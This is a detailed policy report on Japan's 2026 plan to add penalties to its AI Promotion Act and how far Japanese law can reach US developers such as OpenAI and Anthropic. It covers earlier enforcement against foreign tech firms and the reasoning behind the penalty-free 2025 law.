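# Japan's plan to penalize uncooperative AI companies, and its reach over US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic

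## The proposal, the companies and Japan's reliance on them

On 27 November 2026 a Japanese government working group presented the outline of a bill that would let the state penalize AI companies for refusing to cooperate with it. The bill would amend the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, which lets officials investigate and advise AI providers but not penalize them. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that the outline would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Officials still have to draft the bill, and the cabinet has to adopt it and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

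The working group has seven members and is part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. It first met on 28 October 2026. On 18 November it issued a draft outline that set out principles but no penalty amounts. The bill outline followed on 27 November.

### The American suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively. All three companies do business in Japan. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024. According to btw.media's *OpenAI opens its first Asian office in Tokyo for Japanese business*, it had 2 million weekly users in the country at the time, and its corporate customers included subsidiaries of the air-conditioner maker Daikin and the online retailer Rakuten. Anthropic's Japanese arm, Anthropic Japan,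 gave its views to the working group on 11 November 2026, as did OpenAI Japan and Google.

OpenAI also has a powerful local partner in SoftBank, the Japanese technology and telecoms group. In February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced an agreement that gives its companies priority access in Japan to OpenAI's newest models. That November the two formed an equally owned joint venture, SB OAI Japan. It offers Japanese companies services for corporate management and operations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, SoftBank Group launch enterprise AI service for Japan market*.

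A customer in Japan who signs up directly with OpenAI or Anthropic still contracts with an American company. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement named OpenAI, LLC as the contracting party for customers outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland. For Japanese customers, it applied Californian law and required arbitration for most disputes, with the rest going to the courts of San Francisco. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, names a different American entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, for the same customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses contract with Anthropic, PBC, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where they contract with an Irish company. Individuals who use Claude also contract with Anthropic, PBC under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

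Both companies therefore contract with business customers through a local entity in Europe but not in Japan. OpenAI's agreement does allow for resellers, and a Japanese firm that orders through one signs its order form with the reseller. But the Tokyo offices do not supply the models, so an official who wanted to know how a model behaved in an accident would need an answer from the American company.

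### How much Japan uses generative AI

Japan came late to generative AI and is catching up. The most convenient collection of figures is the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides from July 2026 that draws on surveys by Japan's communications ministry and estimates by Microsoft.

| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI, 2023 | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
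| Individuals who have used it, 2024 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| Companies using it at work, 2023 | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Companies using it at work, 2024 | 55.2% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| Share of population using it, early 2026 (Microsoft) | 22.5% | 31.3% | 16.4% | not given |

The ministry's figures and Microsoft's are not directly comparable. China has the highest share of individual users in the ministry's surveys but ranks 59th in Microsoft's estimate, so the methods clearly differ a great deal. Both sources show the same direction for Japan, which Microsoft ranks only 48th by use but third by growth since the first half of 2025.

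The Japanese government also uses generative AI, through a service called Gennai that it runs for its own staff. The AI Basic Plan that the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026 calls for developing Gennai further and spreading its use.

These numbers include everyone who uses generative AI, both people and companies, whoever built the model, so they give only an upper limit on Japan's reliance on American models. The closest figure for a single supplier is ChatGPT's 2 million weekly users in 2024, which is too old to be much of a guide to 2026.

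Better evidence of reliance comes from what Japanese developers are building and what the state is paying for. The working group heard three domestic companies on 11 November: NTT, the former telephone monopoly; Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up; and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's own model developer. Sakana AI's best-documented work for a large customer is deliberately narrow, a system built with the bank MUFG for corporate lending in Japan. It drafts the internal papers for loan approval and helps with early analysis and financial simulations. The Cabinet Office presents it as an example of "vertical AI", meaning a general model with one industry's data and working methods added, and notes that fairly small models of this kind sometimes beat large commercial ones at their speciality. They do not replace ChatGPT or Claude for a company that wants one model for many tasks. SoftBank's position also suggests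 reliance, because the group develops its own models but has still secured early access to OpenAI's.

### "AI sovereignty"

On 19 May 2026 the governing Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) addressed this dependence in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). It proposed replacing the popular idea of "sovereign AI" with what it calls AI sovereignty. The party considers sovereign AI, in the narrow sense of owning a home-grown general-purpose model, an inadequate strategy. A country also needs chips, computing power, cloud services, data, electricity and people to run the systems, and no country leads in all of them.

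The party defines AI sovereignty as Japan having enough control, operating capacity and bargaining power to look after itself, without leaning too heavily on any one country or company. It does not want Japan to make everything at home or to depend on others for everything. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, Japan should have alternatives ready and be able to carry on if a supplier cuts it off. Elsewhere, businesses should go on using the best foreign technology.

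The other half of the strategy is to make foreigners depend on Japan. The party points to chipmaking equipment, where Japan's 28% share of the world market is second to America's, and to the main semiconductor materials, where Japan leads with 53%. It is more pessimistic about software, warning that a handful of foreign companies are coming to dominate the middleware that organizes a firm's data for use by AI, and that Japan urgently needs its own substitute. A state programme with a 2026 budget of 387.3 billion yen is intended mainly for models that control robots, but the party also wants it to produce a base for AI agents on a par with the world's top models by 2027. This target implies that Japan did not have one in May 2026.

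The cabinet adopted the same language in July. In its Basic Plan, it promises to pursue an "open" AI sovereignty in cooperation with like-minded countries and to keep reviewing the rules, including the AI Promotion Act. A government worried about its bargaining power has good reason to seek legal powers over foreign suppliers, as in the present bill. But Japan cannot yet replace those suppliers, so it also has good reason not to drive them away.

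### From guidance to penalty

Japanese authorities usually start with administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), a request or advice that nobody is legally bound to follow. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, guidance works only through voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat anyone worse for declining it. Guidelines for a whole industry can work in much the same way. For example, a government draft urged generative AI operators to disclose how they collect training data, and Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes the draft as not legally binding.

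A recommendation (*kankoku*) is a formal request that a company take a stated measure. It is not binding, and in general Japanese law it counts as a kind of guidance. In practice, it differs from other guidance because statutes usually make it the step before an order. An order (*meirei*) is legally binding, and a company that breaches one can face a penalty.

According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Kyodo news agency, the government would first recommend improvements to a company whose safety measures it found inadequate. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government would order it to comply, and would punish it only if it still refused. Lawyers can describe this as an indirect penalty, because the state punishes disobedience rather than the underlying conduct. Under the bill, a developer whose model helped a criminal break into a hospital's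 computers would be punished only if it defied an order to fix the failure.

Under the draft outline of 18 November, breaching a duty to report is itself a ground for a penalty, as is breaching an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

Japanese companies have reasons to obey a ministry's request even when it carries no sanction. A bank or telephone company deals with the same ministry for decades and will need its approval for something else next year. The law against retaliation is hard to invoke when the ministry is merely slow or unenthusiastic. Companies also dislike the publicity of refusing. An industry that follows guidance may persuade officials that they need no binding law, and avoiding one is often easier for both sides.

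Much of this affects foreign AI developers less. OpenAI needs no licence under the AI Promotion Act to offer ChatGPT in Japan, so the Cabinet Office has no approval to delay. Reputation, the hope of avoiding stricter rules and the prospect of government contracts still give foreign developers reasons to cooperate, but weaker ones than a licence requirement would. The draft outline records that some businesses did not cooperate when the government investigated under the existing Act, but it does not identify them, and they were not necessarily American.

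### Making a rule and enforcing it

Extraterritorial application means applying a country's law to a person or company abroad. States routinely do this when conduct elsewhere has effects at home, and the draft outline would do it openly by covering foreign AI services that have a certain amount of use in Japan. But enforcement jurisdiction, a state's power to carry out its law by inspection, seizure or collection, normally ends at the border. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished the two in the 1927 *Lotus* case, saying that a state may legislate about events abroad more freely than it may act there.

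Suppose Japan required every chatbot provider with a million Japanese users to report serious accidents within three days, and a San Francisco company with no office in Japan didn't report one. The company would have broken a rule that Japan can make, but Japanese officials could not enter its San Francisco office to copy files, or seize money from its Californian bank account, unless the United States allowed it. If the company had an office in Tokyo, or Japanese customers owed it money, officials could inspect that office or seize that money.

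One common way to narrow the gap is to require a foreign company to name a domestic representative, a person or office in the country that receives official documents and answers for the company. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement gave a San Francisco address for legal notices to the American company that served customers in Japan. A representative in Tokyo would let officials deliver documents within Japan, but would not by itself put the company's servers or money there.

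### From the panel to the Diet

The prime minister leads Japan's AI policy as head of the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister. A 16-member panel of experts from industry, universities and elsewhere sits below the headquarters, and the working group is under that panel. These experts can advise but cannot make law, and the cabinet may change what they propose.

Once the outline is settled, Cabinet Office officials draft the bill and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, checks it against existing statutes. The governing parties normally review the text too, and their members can change it before the opposition sees it. The cabinet then adopts the bill and submits it to one house of the Diet. A committee examines it, the full house votes, and the other house repeats the process.

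Earlier in November the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026). For the bill itself, Jiji Press reported only that the government wants to finalize it early. The natural time to submit it is the 2027 ordinary session of the Diet. Under the Diet Act, that session opens in January as a rule and lasts 150 days, so it would normally run until about June.

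The Diet passed the original Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. If an amendment passed in June 2027 and took as long to come into force, it would bind companies from about September of that year. It could well take longer, because the government has yet to decide how capable a model must be, and how many Japanese users it must have, before the new duties apply.

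## How Japan has applied its laws to foreign technology companies, 2017 to 2026

The AI bill would join several Japanese laws that already cover companies abroad. Since 2017, Japanese courts and regulators have applied competition, telecommunications, company, privacy and patent law to foreign technology companies, most of them American. They have often secured compliance, usually without imposing penalties.

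### A cartel formed outside Japan

For a long time Japan would not apply its competition law to foreign cartels, even those that affected the Japanese market. Michaels (2017), in *Japan adopts effects doctrine in antitrust law*, traces the change to a study group's 1990 recommendation, after which the Japan Fair Trade Commission increasingly acted against conduct abroad. According to Mondaq's *Japan's Supreme Court rules that competition law can apply to price fixing*, the Supreme Court upheld this practice on 12 December 2017.

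The case concerned cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass screens in older televisions. From about May 2003, sales staff from several Asian manufacturers met outside Japan and agreed on minimum target prices, usually every quarter. The buyers were factories in Southeast Asia that made televisions for five Japanese companies, among them Sharp and Sanyo. The agreement lasted until March 2007, when the Taiwanese manufacturer Chunghwa withdrew, partly because it was worried about competition law. In February 2010 the commission ordered Samsung SDI's Malaysian subsidiary to pay a surcharge of 1,373,620,000 yen, calculated from its sales of the tubes.

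The subsidiary objected that the companies had made their agreement outside Japan and that the direct buyers were also abroad. In *2016 (Gyo-Hi) 233*, the Supreme Court of Japan acknowledged that the Antimonopoly Act has no provision on conduct abroad. But it reasoned from the Act's purpose that if a cartel damages free competition in Japan, the commission may issue orders against its members wherever they made their agreement.

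The court still had to find some damage in Japan, since the tubes went from one foreign factory to another. It did so by treating each Japanese television maker and its factories as one economic unit, because the makers chose the suppliers, negotiated prices and volumes, and told the factories what to buy. That made the Japanese parent one of the cartel's customers. The court also refused to limit the surcharge to goods delivered in Japan, because the rules for calculating the surcharge contain no such limit.

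Michaels thinks the court in effect adopted the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad because of its effects at home, and that the doctrine appears to go very far. An AI company that sells directly to people in Japan has a much simpler link to the country than Samsung's subsidiary did. But the subsidiary fought the case through the Japanese courts for years, and its defeat established that Japan could apply the rule to it. The case did not settle what Japan could do about a company that ignored the order.

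### Telecommunications and the domestic representative

The Diet amended the Telecommunications Business Act on 15 May 2020 with foreign operators in mind, and the changes came into force on 1 April 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *Japan's Efforts to Strengthen the Effectiveness of Enforcement Against Foreign Telecommunications Operators*. A telecommunications regulator deals with operators continually, whereas a cartel case concerns past conduct, so the regulator needs someone to contact.

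The Act covers a company that supplies telecommunications services from abroad if it clearly intends to serve people in Japan. In *外国法人等に対する法執行の実効性の確保 施行状況について* (2024), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists three signs of this intention, any one of which can be enough:

- The company offers the service in Japanese.
- Customers can pay for it in yen.
- The company advertises or promotes its use in Japan.

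ChatGPT and Claude would easily meet this test, but that alone does not bring them under the Act. The Act regulates telecommunications services, such as carrying messages between other people, and a chatbot's main function is to produce its own answers.

A foreign operator that the Act covers must register with the ministry or notify it, depending on the service, and name a domestic representative at the same time. The ministry expects to use the representative for routine contact as well as official notices. In nearly every other respect, foreign operators follow the same rules as Japanese ones.

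Foreign operators are also subject to orders and criminal penalties. For example, running a telecommunications business without a required registration carries up to three years' imprisonment, a fine of up to 2 million yen, or both (DLA Piper, 2020). The minister can also publish the name of a company that breaks the law. According to an English summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the company first gets a chance to give its opinion, and its domestic representative receives the notice of this. Because publishing a name requires no power abroad, it may be a more credible threat than orders or criminal penalties to a company with a reputation to protect.

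Most of the well-known companies complied, and by the end of June 2024 the filers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, X, Zoom, Discord, Spotify and TikTok. Some groups filed through the Japanese company that supplies their service locally, including Apple through iTunes K.K. and Uber through its Japanese subsidiary. The ministry reported that the representatives were serving as contact points as intended, including for accident reports, which are similar to what the government now wants from AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list, but it covers only the main foreign filers.

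The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *情報通信審議会 電気通信事業政策部会 通信政策特別委員会（第15回） 議事録* (2024), the minutes of an expert panel meeting on 9 August 2024, records an official asking how to make enforcement against foreign companies effective, three years into the new rules. The official mentioned companies that had not filed and the need to get them to do so. A domestic representative can help the ministry only if a company names one.

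### The 2022 registration drive

The telecommunications filings also gave the government a list of companies that might be breaking the Companies Act. That law requires a foreign company that does business continuously in Japan to appoint at least one representative who lives there and to register within three weeks. This representative has a wider role than the telecommunications representative, because they can act for the company in court.

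Japanese law once also required such a company to have a place of business in the country. Matsuzawa (2022), of the NLI Research Institute, explains that the Diet dropped this requirement in 2005 as trade moved online, leaving only the requirements to have a representative and to register. The main practical benefit of registration is that people in Japan can sue the company locally. The representative's address determines where they can sue, so someone can sue a company in Delaware in a Tokyo court if its representative lives there.

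The missing registrations mattered most to victims of online abuse, who often need a court order to find out who wrote a post. If the platform had no representative in Japan, they had to send documents abroad and wait. In April 2021 a committee of the Diet's lower house discussed the problem, and the house asked the ministries to press foreign companies to register. On 29 March 2022 the justice and communications ministries wrote to 48 companies that had filed under the telecommunications law but had not registered. Morrison Foerster's *Summary Update on Enforcement of Commercial Registration System for Foreign Companies*, citing the justice minister, reports that the letters asked the companies to register or explain why they would not.

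Some companies argued that they only provided services over the internet, and so were not continuously doing business from a base in Japan. They also thought it was enough to register their Japanese units, such as marketing units, according to NEWS.am, which cites the Nikkei newspaper. The government did not accept this, because the Japanese unit was often not the company that supplied the service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Tokyo offices are also not the companies that supply their services.

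In June the Justice Ministry warned 42 companies that they would face penalties if they did not comply by 13 June. Clifford Chance's *Google, Meta and other Big Tech companies required to register headquarters* (2022) describes the next step as a lawsuit against seven companies that had refused or failed to answer. According to DLA Piper's more exact description (2023), the ministry submitted the companies' names to the Tokyo District Court on 30 June and recommended penalty orders.

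Google registered on 7 July and Microsoft on 11 July. Asia News Network's *Google, Microsoft registered in Japan as foreign tech firms* (2022) reported on 31 companies that had until 22 July to comply. By then, 13 had registered, four had suspended or left the telecommunications business, and 14 had not registered. On 23 August, ministry officials said that 28 of the original 48 companies (58%) had registered or applied, according to Arab News' *28 foreign IT companies registering in Japan as asked* (2022). These included Meta, which had registered, and Twitter, which had applied.

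The fines cannot explain this. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Do you remember to register a Foreign Company?*, the larger fine, up to 1 million yen, applies to the company's representative in Japan. A company that has ignored the law completely may not have a representative to fine. The fine for doing business without registering only equals the registration tax the company should have paid, which Morrison Foerster puts at 60,000 yen for a company without a branch office in Japan and 90,000 yen for one with a branch.

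Registration could cost a company much more than that. Clifford Chance notes that it might lead the tax authorities to find that the company had a taxable presence in Japan, and suggests that this worry, along with the low fines, had kept companies from registering. Enforcement changed in March 2022, while the law and the fines stayed the same. The government wrote to each company, set a deadline and took some of those that refused to court. This was apparently enough to get a company like Google to register, since it has a large business in Japan and many other dealings with its government. The seven still did not register, and the Justice Ministry had no stronger penalty in the Companies Act to use against them.

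### Privacy law and the warning to OpenAI

Japan's privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, is the closest of these laws to the AI bill, both in how it works and in which companies it has affected. It covers foreign companies that handle the personal data of people in Japan in connection with supplying them goods or services. Before April 2022, the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could only give foreign companies advice and recommendations. An amendment that took effect that month allowed it to demand reports from them and issue orders.

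Under the privacy law, a company that fails to report, or reports falsely, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen. If a company disobeys an order, the individual responsible faces up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. The commission can also publicly announce the company's disobedience. The government wants indirect penalties of this kind for AI. The AI bill's draft outline also penalizes missing or false reports and disobeyed orders, but it doesn't specify amounts.

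The commission used the mildest of its powers on OpenAI. In a notice published on 2 June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, it warned the company about sensitive personal information, such as medical history, which Japanese law generally forbids a company to obtain without the person's consent. The commission asked OpenAI to take steps to keep such information out of the material it gathered for training, to reduce what it had gathered anyway, and to delete or anonymize whatever remained before using it. It also warned OpenAI to tell both users and non-users of ChatGPT, in Japanese, what it used their personal information for.

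The warning was only administrative guidance, though the commission reserved the right to take further measures if it had new concerns. The warning is the clearest case of a Japanese regulator asking a frontier developer to change how it builds its models, but the commission stopped there and did not use the order or the 100 million yen fine.

Three years later the Diet loosened the rule behind most of the warning. On 10 July 2026 it amended the privacy law to let companies collect and share personal data without consent if they use it only for statistical analysis or AI development. The exemption covers sensitive data, including criminal records, race and medical history, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Some opposition parties had wanted the exemption to exclude such data.

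In return, the amendment adds a new penalty for companies that illegally obtain or use personal data. They will have to pay an amount equal to the profit they made from it, but only in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people. Unlike the fine for disobeying an order, this penalty applies to the misuse itself and requires no prior warning. A large developer could in principle owe far more than 100 million yen, although it would be difficult to work out how much of a model's profit came from unlawfully used data. Business groups feared that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses, while opposition parties thought the system too weak. The amendment is due to take effect within two years of its promulgation, so the new penalty may not apply until 2028.

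### Laws for the largest platforms

Japan has also passed three laws aimed at large online companies. Under each, the regulator designates which companies must comply, usually by size, and may designate a foreign parent company directly.

| Law | In force | Foreign groups designated | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital platform transparency law | February 2021 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta | Fine of up to 1 million yen for disobeying an order |
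| Information Distribution Platform Act | April 2025 | Google, Meta, TikTok, X | For disobeying an order, up to one year's imprisonment or 1 million yen for individuals and 100 million yen for companies |
| Smartphone competition law | December 2025 (in full) | Apple, Google | Surcharge of 20% of relevant sales in Japan |

The transparency law protects businesses that depend on a platform, such as shops on Amazon and developers in Apple's App Store. A designated platform must disclose its main terms, give notice of changes and have a complaints procedure. Each year it reports to the economy ministry, which publishes an assessment. Platforms decide how to treat their business customers fairly, and the law relies on the ministry's published criticism to make them improve. A fine of 1 million yen is too small to matter to Apple, Google and the other designated companies, so the law mostly tests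 whether big foreign companies will file reports and answer questions, which they have done.

The Information Distribution Platform Act, which covers defamation and other harmful posts, requires the largest social media services to receive removal requests, have people with suitable expertise review them, and tell the requester the decision, normally within a week. They must also publish their criteria for removing posts, and foreign companies must name a representative in Japan. If a company does not comply, the communications minister can issue a recommendation and then an order. Only disobeying the order leads to the penalties in the table. The maximum penalties match those in the privacy law, which suggests that Japanese drafters use a roughly standard maximum for companies that defy an order.

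The smartphone law is much tougher. The Fair Trade Commission designated Apple, its Japanese subsidiary iTunes K.K. and Google under it in March 2025. The law bars them from blocking rival app stores or forcing developers to use their payment systems, and requires them to offer users a choice of browser and search engine. For the most serious breaches, the commission can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales, twice the rate in the cathode-ray tube case, and 30% for a repeat offence. Because the surcharge grows with sales, a large company cannot treat it as a minor cost.

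Both companies changed their products in Japan before the law came fully into force on 18 December 2025, despite American complaints about it. Apple opened the iPhone there to other app stores and payment methods, but charges fees on many of the sales made through them. The commission has therefore obtained real changes to products designed in California, although Apple's fees make it debatable how much competition those changes will produce.

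On 15 April 2025 the commission used the older Antimonopoly Act, rather than the new law, to order Google to stop requiring phone manufacturers to install and favour its search and browser apps in order to get its app store. Google also had to appoint an independent monitor to report on its compliance for five years. The order carried no surcharge, but it is the strongest precedent for an AI order because a Japanese authority directly ordered an American company to change its conduct and accept independent monitoring.

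### Dwango v. FC2

On 3 March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court again considered activity abroad, this time in two patent cases. Dwango, which runs the Japanese video site Niconico, holds patents on showing viewers' comments as text that moves across a video. It sued FC2, a company incorporated in Nevada whose video services displayed comments in a similar way. FC2's servers were in the United States, and a Japanese patent is effective only in Japan.

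One case concerned the program that FC2 sent to viewers' computers, and the other concerned the whole system of the server and the viewers' computers connected to it. In the second case, the Tokyo District Court ruled for FC2 in 2022 because part of the system was outside Japan. The Intellectual Property High Court reversed that ruling in 2023, and FC2 appealed.

The Supreme Court ruled against FC2 in both cases. It reasoned that information now crosses borders easily, and that a company should not escape a Japanese patent merely by putting a server abroad. It said courts should consider whether the activity as a whole takes place, in substance, in Japan. FC2's service reached viewers in Japan, worked on their computers there, and affected the patent's owner economically there, and the location of the servers made no particular difference.

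ChatGPT and Claude may also reach Japanese users from computers in another country, so the court's reasoning would be useful to a government lawyer defending an AI order. The case is only an analogy, because the court was interpreting patent law in a dispute between two companies. The AI bill's draft outline avoids the need for that analogy by expressly covering foreign services. The ruling also gave Dwango no power in Nevada.

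### What produced compliance

Foreign companies have complied most readily when they earned a lot in Japan and the authorities asked them for something specific. They named domestic representatives, registered as companies and filed reports under threat of fines that were trivial to them. When Japan wanted Apple and Google to give up some control over their app stores, which was worth far more to them, it passed a law with correspondingly larger penalties. On this evidence, a small fine may be enough to get an AI developer to report an accident, but not necessarily to make it withhold or redesign a model.

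The privacy and online platform laws most resemble the AI bill in their criminal penalties for defying an order, but those penalties remain untested against a large foreign technology company. Japan's ability to collect a penalty from a company with no representative, office or money in the country is also untested. The closest test came in 2022, when the Justice Ministry took the seven companies to court for doing business unregistered, but the most the court could impose for that was 90,000 yen.

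## Why the 2025 AI law has no penalties

A year before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, the Japanese government was considering binding rules for companies, including foreign ones, that develop the largest AI models. It put that idea aside and wrote a law that relies on companies' cooperation, because officials thought Japan was using too little AI and existing laws already covered most of the harm AI could do.

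### From Hiroshima to the paper of May 2024

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and, after the group's Hiroshima summit that May, started the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on international rules for generative AI. In December, the G7 leaders approved guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced systems. Under the principles, developers should, for example, identify and deal with risks before and after they release a system. Neither document is legally binding. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process.

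Japan took the same approach at home. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries issued guidelines for AI businesses, which set goals such as safety and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them. The following month the government's AI Strategy Team explained why in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). It argued that an ageing Japan needed AI to make up for its shortage of workers, and that detailed rules could hold back a technology changing faster than the Diet could legislate.

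But the team also saw that Japan's approach was diverging from its partners'. The European Union was about to impose duties on providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties for models trained using more than about 10²⁵ calculations. The United States was requiring reports from developers of models trained using more than 10²⁶. By the team's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Japan had no binding law aimed at large or high-risk models, and the team suggested considering one. A statute could set basic duties to manage risks and disclose information, and officials and companies could work out the details together in a body such as AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute.

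The AI Strategy Team thought any such law should cover foreign companies offering AI in Japan, and the government needed an effective way to deal with companies that ignored it. The team also reported calls for the government to order improvements and publish companies' names where their AI was likely to be misused. It acknowledged the objection that rules might be too difficult to enforce online against uncooperative developers, Japanese or foreign. In these respects, the team's paper is closer to the 2026 bill than to the Act the Diet passed in between.

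### The case against penalties

In July 2024 the government set up an expert study group on AI regulation. It heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese arm, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The group and the AI Strategy Council, the panel above it, issued their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025.

By then Cabinet Office officials had been drafting a bill for months. Their November 2024 paper explaining the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau has a table of contents that lists principles, policies, a strategy and a headquarters, but not enforcement. The study group published its draft report only on 26 December, so the report may have justified a choice that officials had largely made already.

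The study group accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but objected that they can also hold back an industry. It added that a rule backed by punishment has to be precise, which takes time and makes the rule less flexible. The EU and the United States had used the amount of computation to decide which models to regulate, but highly capable models that did not depend on size were appearing. The group recommended regulating by law only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. It also argued that a law without penalties could have some effect, because writing a duty into a statute puts pressure on companies in Japan and abroad.

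Japan's experience gives only limited support for that last claim, because many foreign technology companies ignored their legal duty to register until the government pressed them in 2022.

In its interim report, the study group also feared that a new rule would make Japanese companies, which have a reputation for taking compliance seriously, too hesitant about research and products that the rule did not prohibit. The group cited no evidence for this. Even if it is true, it is no reason to avoid penalizing a foreign developer that ignores requests.

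The group based its confidence in existing law on a list of risks and the statutes that cover them. The Criminal Code already applied to people who used AI to write computer viruses or commit fraud, and Japan had seen cases of both. Copyright, privacy and product safety laws covered other risks. The group found relevant law for every risk except people losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as humans. But many of these laws deal with the person who misuses AI. Outside fields such as privacy, they give officials little power to ask a developer why its model helped.

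The group left it to the ministries responsible for national security to consider further measures against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are one of the main risks the 2026 bill addresses.

### Low use and public unease

A large part of the argument for a light law was Japan's low use of generative AI, which the study group called a threat to the country's competitiveness. Private investment in AI was also low. The government's overview of the bill put it at about $700 million in 2023, 12th in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States.

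Public opinion seemed to favour stricter rules. In a survey of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. Officials treated this unease mainly as a reason people were not using AI. *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), their January paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not were more worried. They concluded that Japan had to relieve people's fears to increase use, and that measures such as greater transparency would help. The poll is weak evidence that using AI reassures people, since those who are already hopeful are more likely to try it.

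The study group also wanted Japan's rules to work alongside other countries' rules, so that Japanese companies could sell abroad more easily and people in Japan could keep using AI services from around the world. The Hiroshima documents were the obvious common standard, and Japan had led the work on them. The American reporting requirement could no longer serve as a model because the United States had revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025. The group mentioned the revocation but did not give it as a reason for avoiding penalties, and officials had drafted a bill without an enforcement chapter before the order was revoked.

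### Objections to a light law

The government received 4,557 comments on the draft report in four weeks. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the meeting that approved the report. Around three-quarters of the individuals' comments concerned matters such as false information and regulation. The other 340 comments came from 38 companies and organizations, which tended to worry about excessive government inquiries and certification schemes, and about departing from international rules. Officials made some additions to the report but did not change its substance.

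Some of the experts had reservations too. One, unnamed in the minutes, said that innovation and regulation need not conflict, but that when they do, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term. This member wanted a system that would work in practice. Another asked for stronger protection against discrimination, invasions of privacy and AI-assisted fraud. A member speaking for business supported the report's balance between innovation and risk. Nobody objected to adopting the report, and the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, said the government aimed to submit a bill during the Diet session then under way.

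### A duty to cooperate

Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act covers anyone who develops or supplies products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in business. It therefore applies to both a chatbot developer and a shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. Under the Act, these businesses "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Universities, research institutes and ordinary citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate.

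The officials modelled the Act on a 2014 law promoting health research and the medical industry, which sets out principles and policies in much the same order. That law says only that businesses must *endeavour* to cooperate, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau asked why the AI Promotion Act's wording on businesses was stronger. The Cabinet Office replied on 20 January 2025 that AI can encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and that businesses hope to profit from it despite these risks. It said they might therefore have a responsibility to cooperate with measures to ensure AI is used properly. In its main paper, the Cabinet Office also emphasized businesses' role in putting research into everyday use.

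Neither explanation mentions a way to make a business cooperate. The drafters seem to have used "must" to express how much responsibility businesses bear, not to create a duty officials could enforce.

Article 13 tells the government to produce guidelines in line with international norms, such as the Hiroshima code. The Cabinet Office similarly told the bureau that these norms do not necessarily require countries to impose binding rules on their own people, so guidelines without legal force were an acceptable response.

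### What the drafters said about foreign companies

The study group said the law should treat foreign AI companies like Japanese ones. Foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, and exempting them from any duties could put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage. Because distance can make it hard to get foreign companies to comply, the group recommended considering a rule that expressly covered them. Officials could approach a company through its Japanese branch or representative, if it had one.

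The Act does not follow this recommendation closely. Article 7 neither mentions nor excludes foreign companies, and the Act does not require them to name a domestic representative. The Cabinet Office's January paper contains little about enforcement against them. It describes American technology giants as dominating basic AI research and keeping their findings secret, but only to argue for more Japanese research. It also cites the fact that AI services cross borders as a reason to cooperate internationally and watch what other countries do.

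### When a company does not answer

Article 16 requires the state to gather information on AI in Japan and abroad, and to analyze cases where improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. The state must use what it learns to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". The study group had argued that these investigations could not work without companies' help, and that officials therefore needed a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information.

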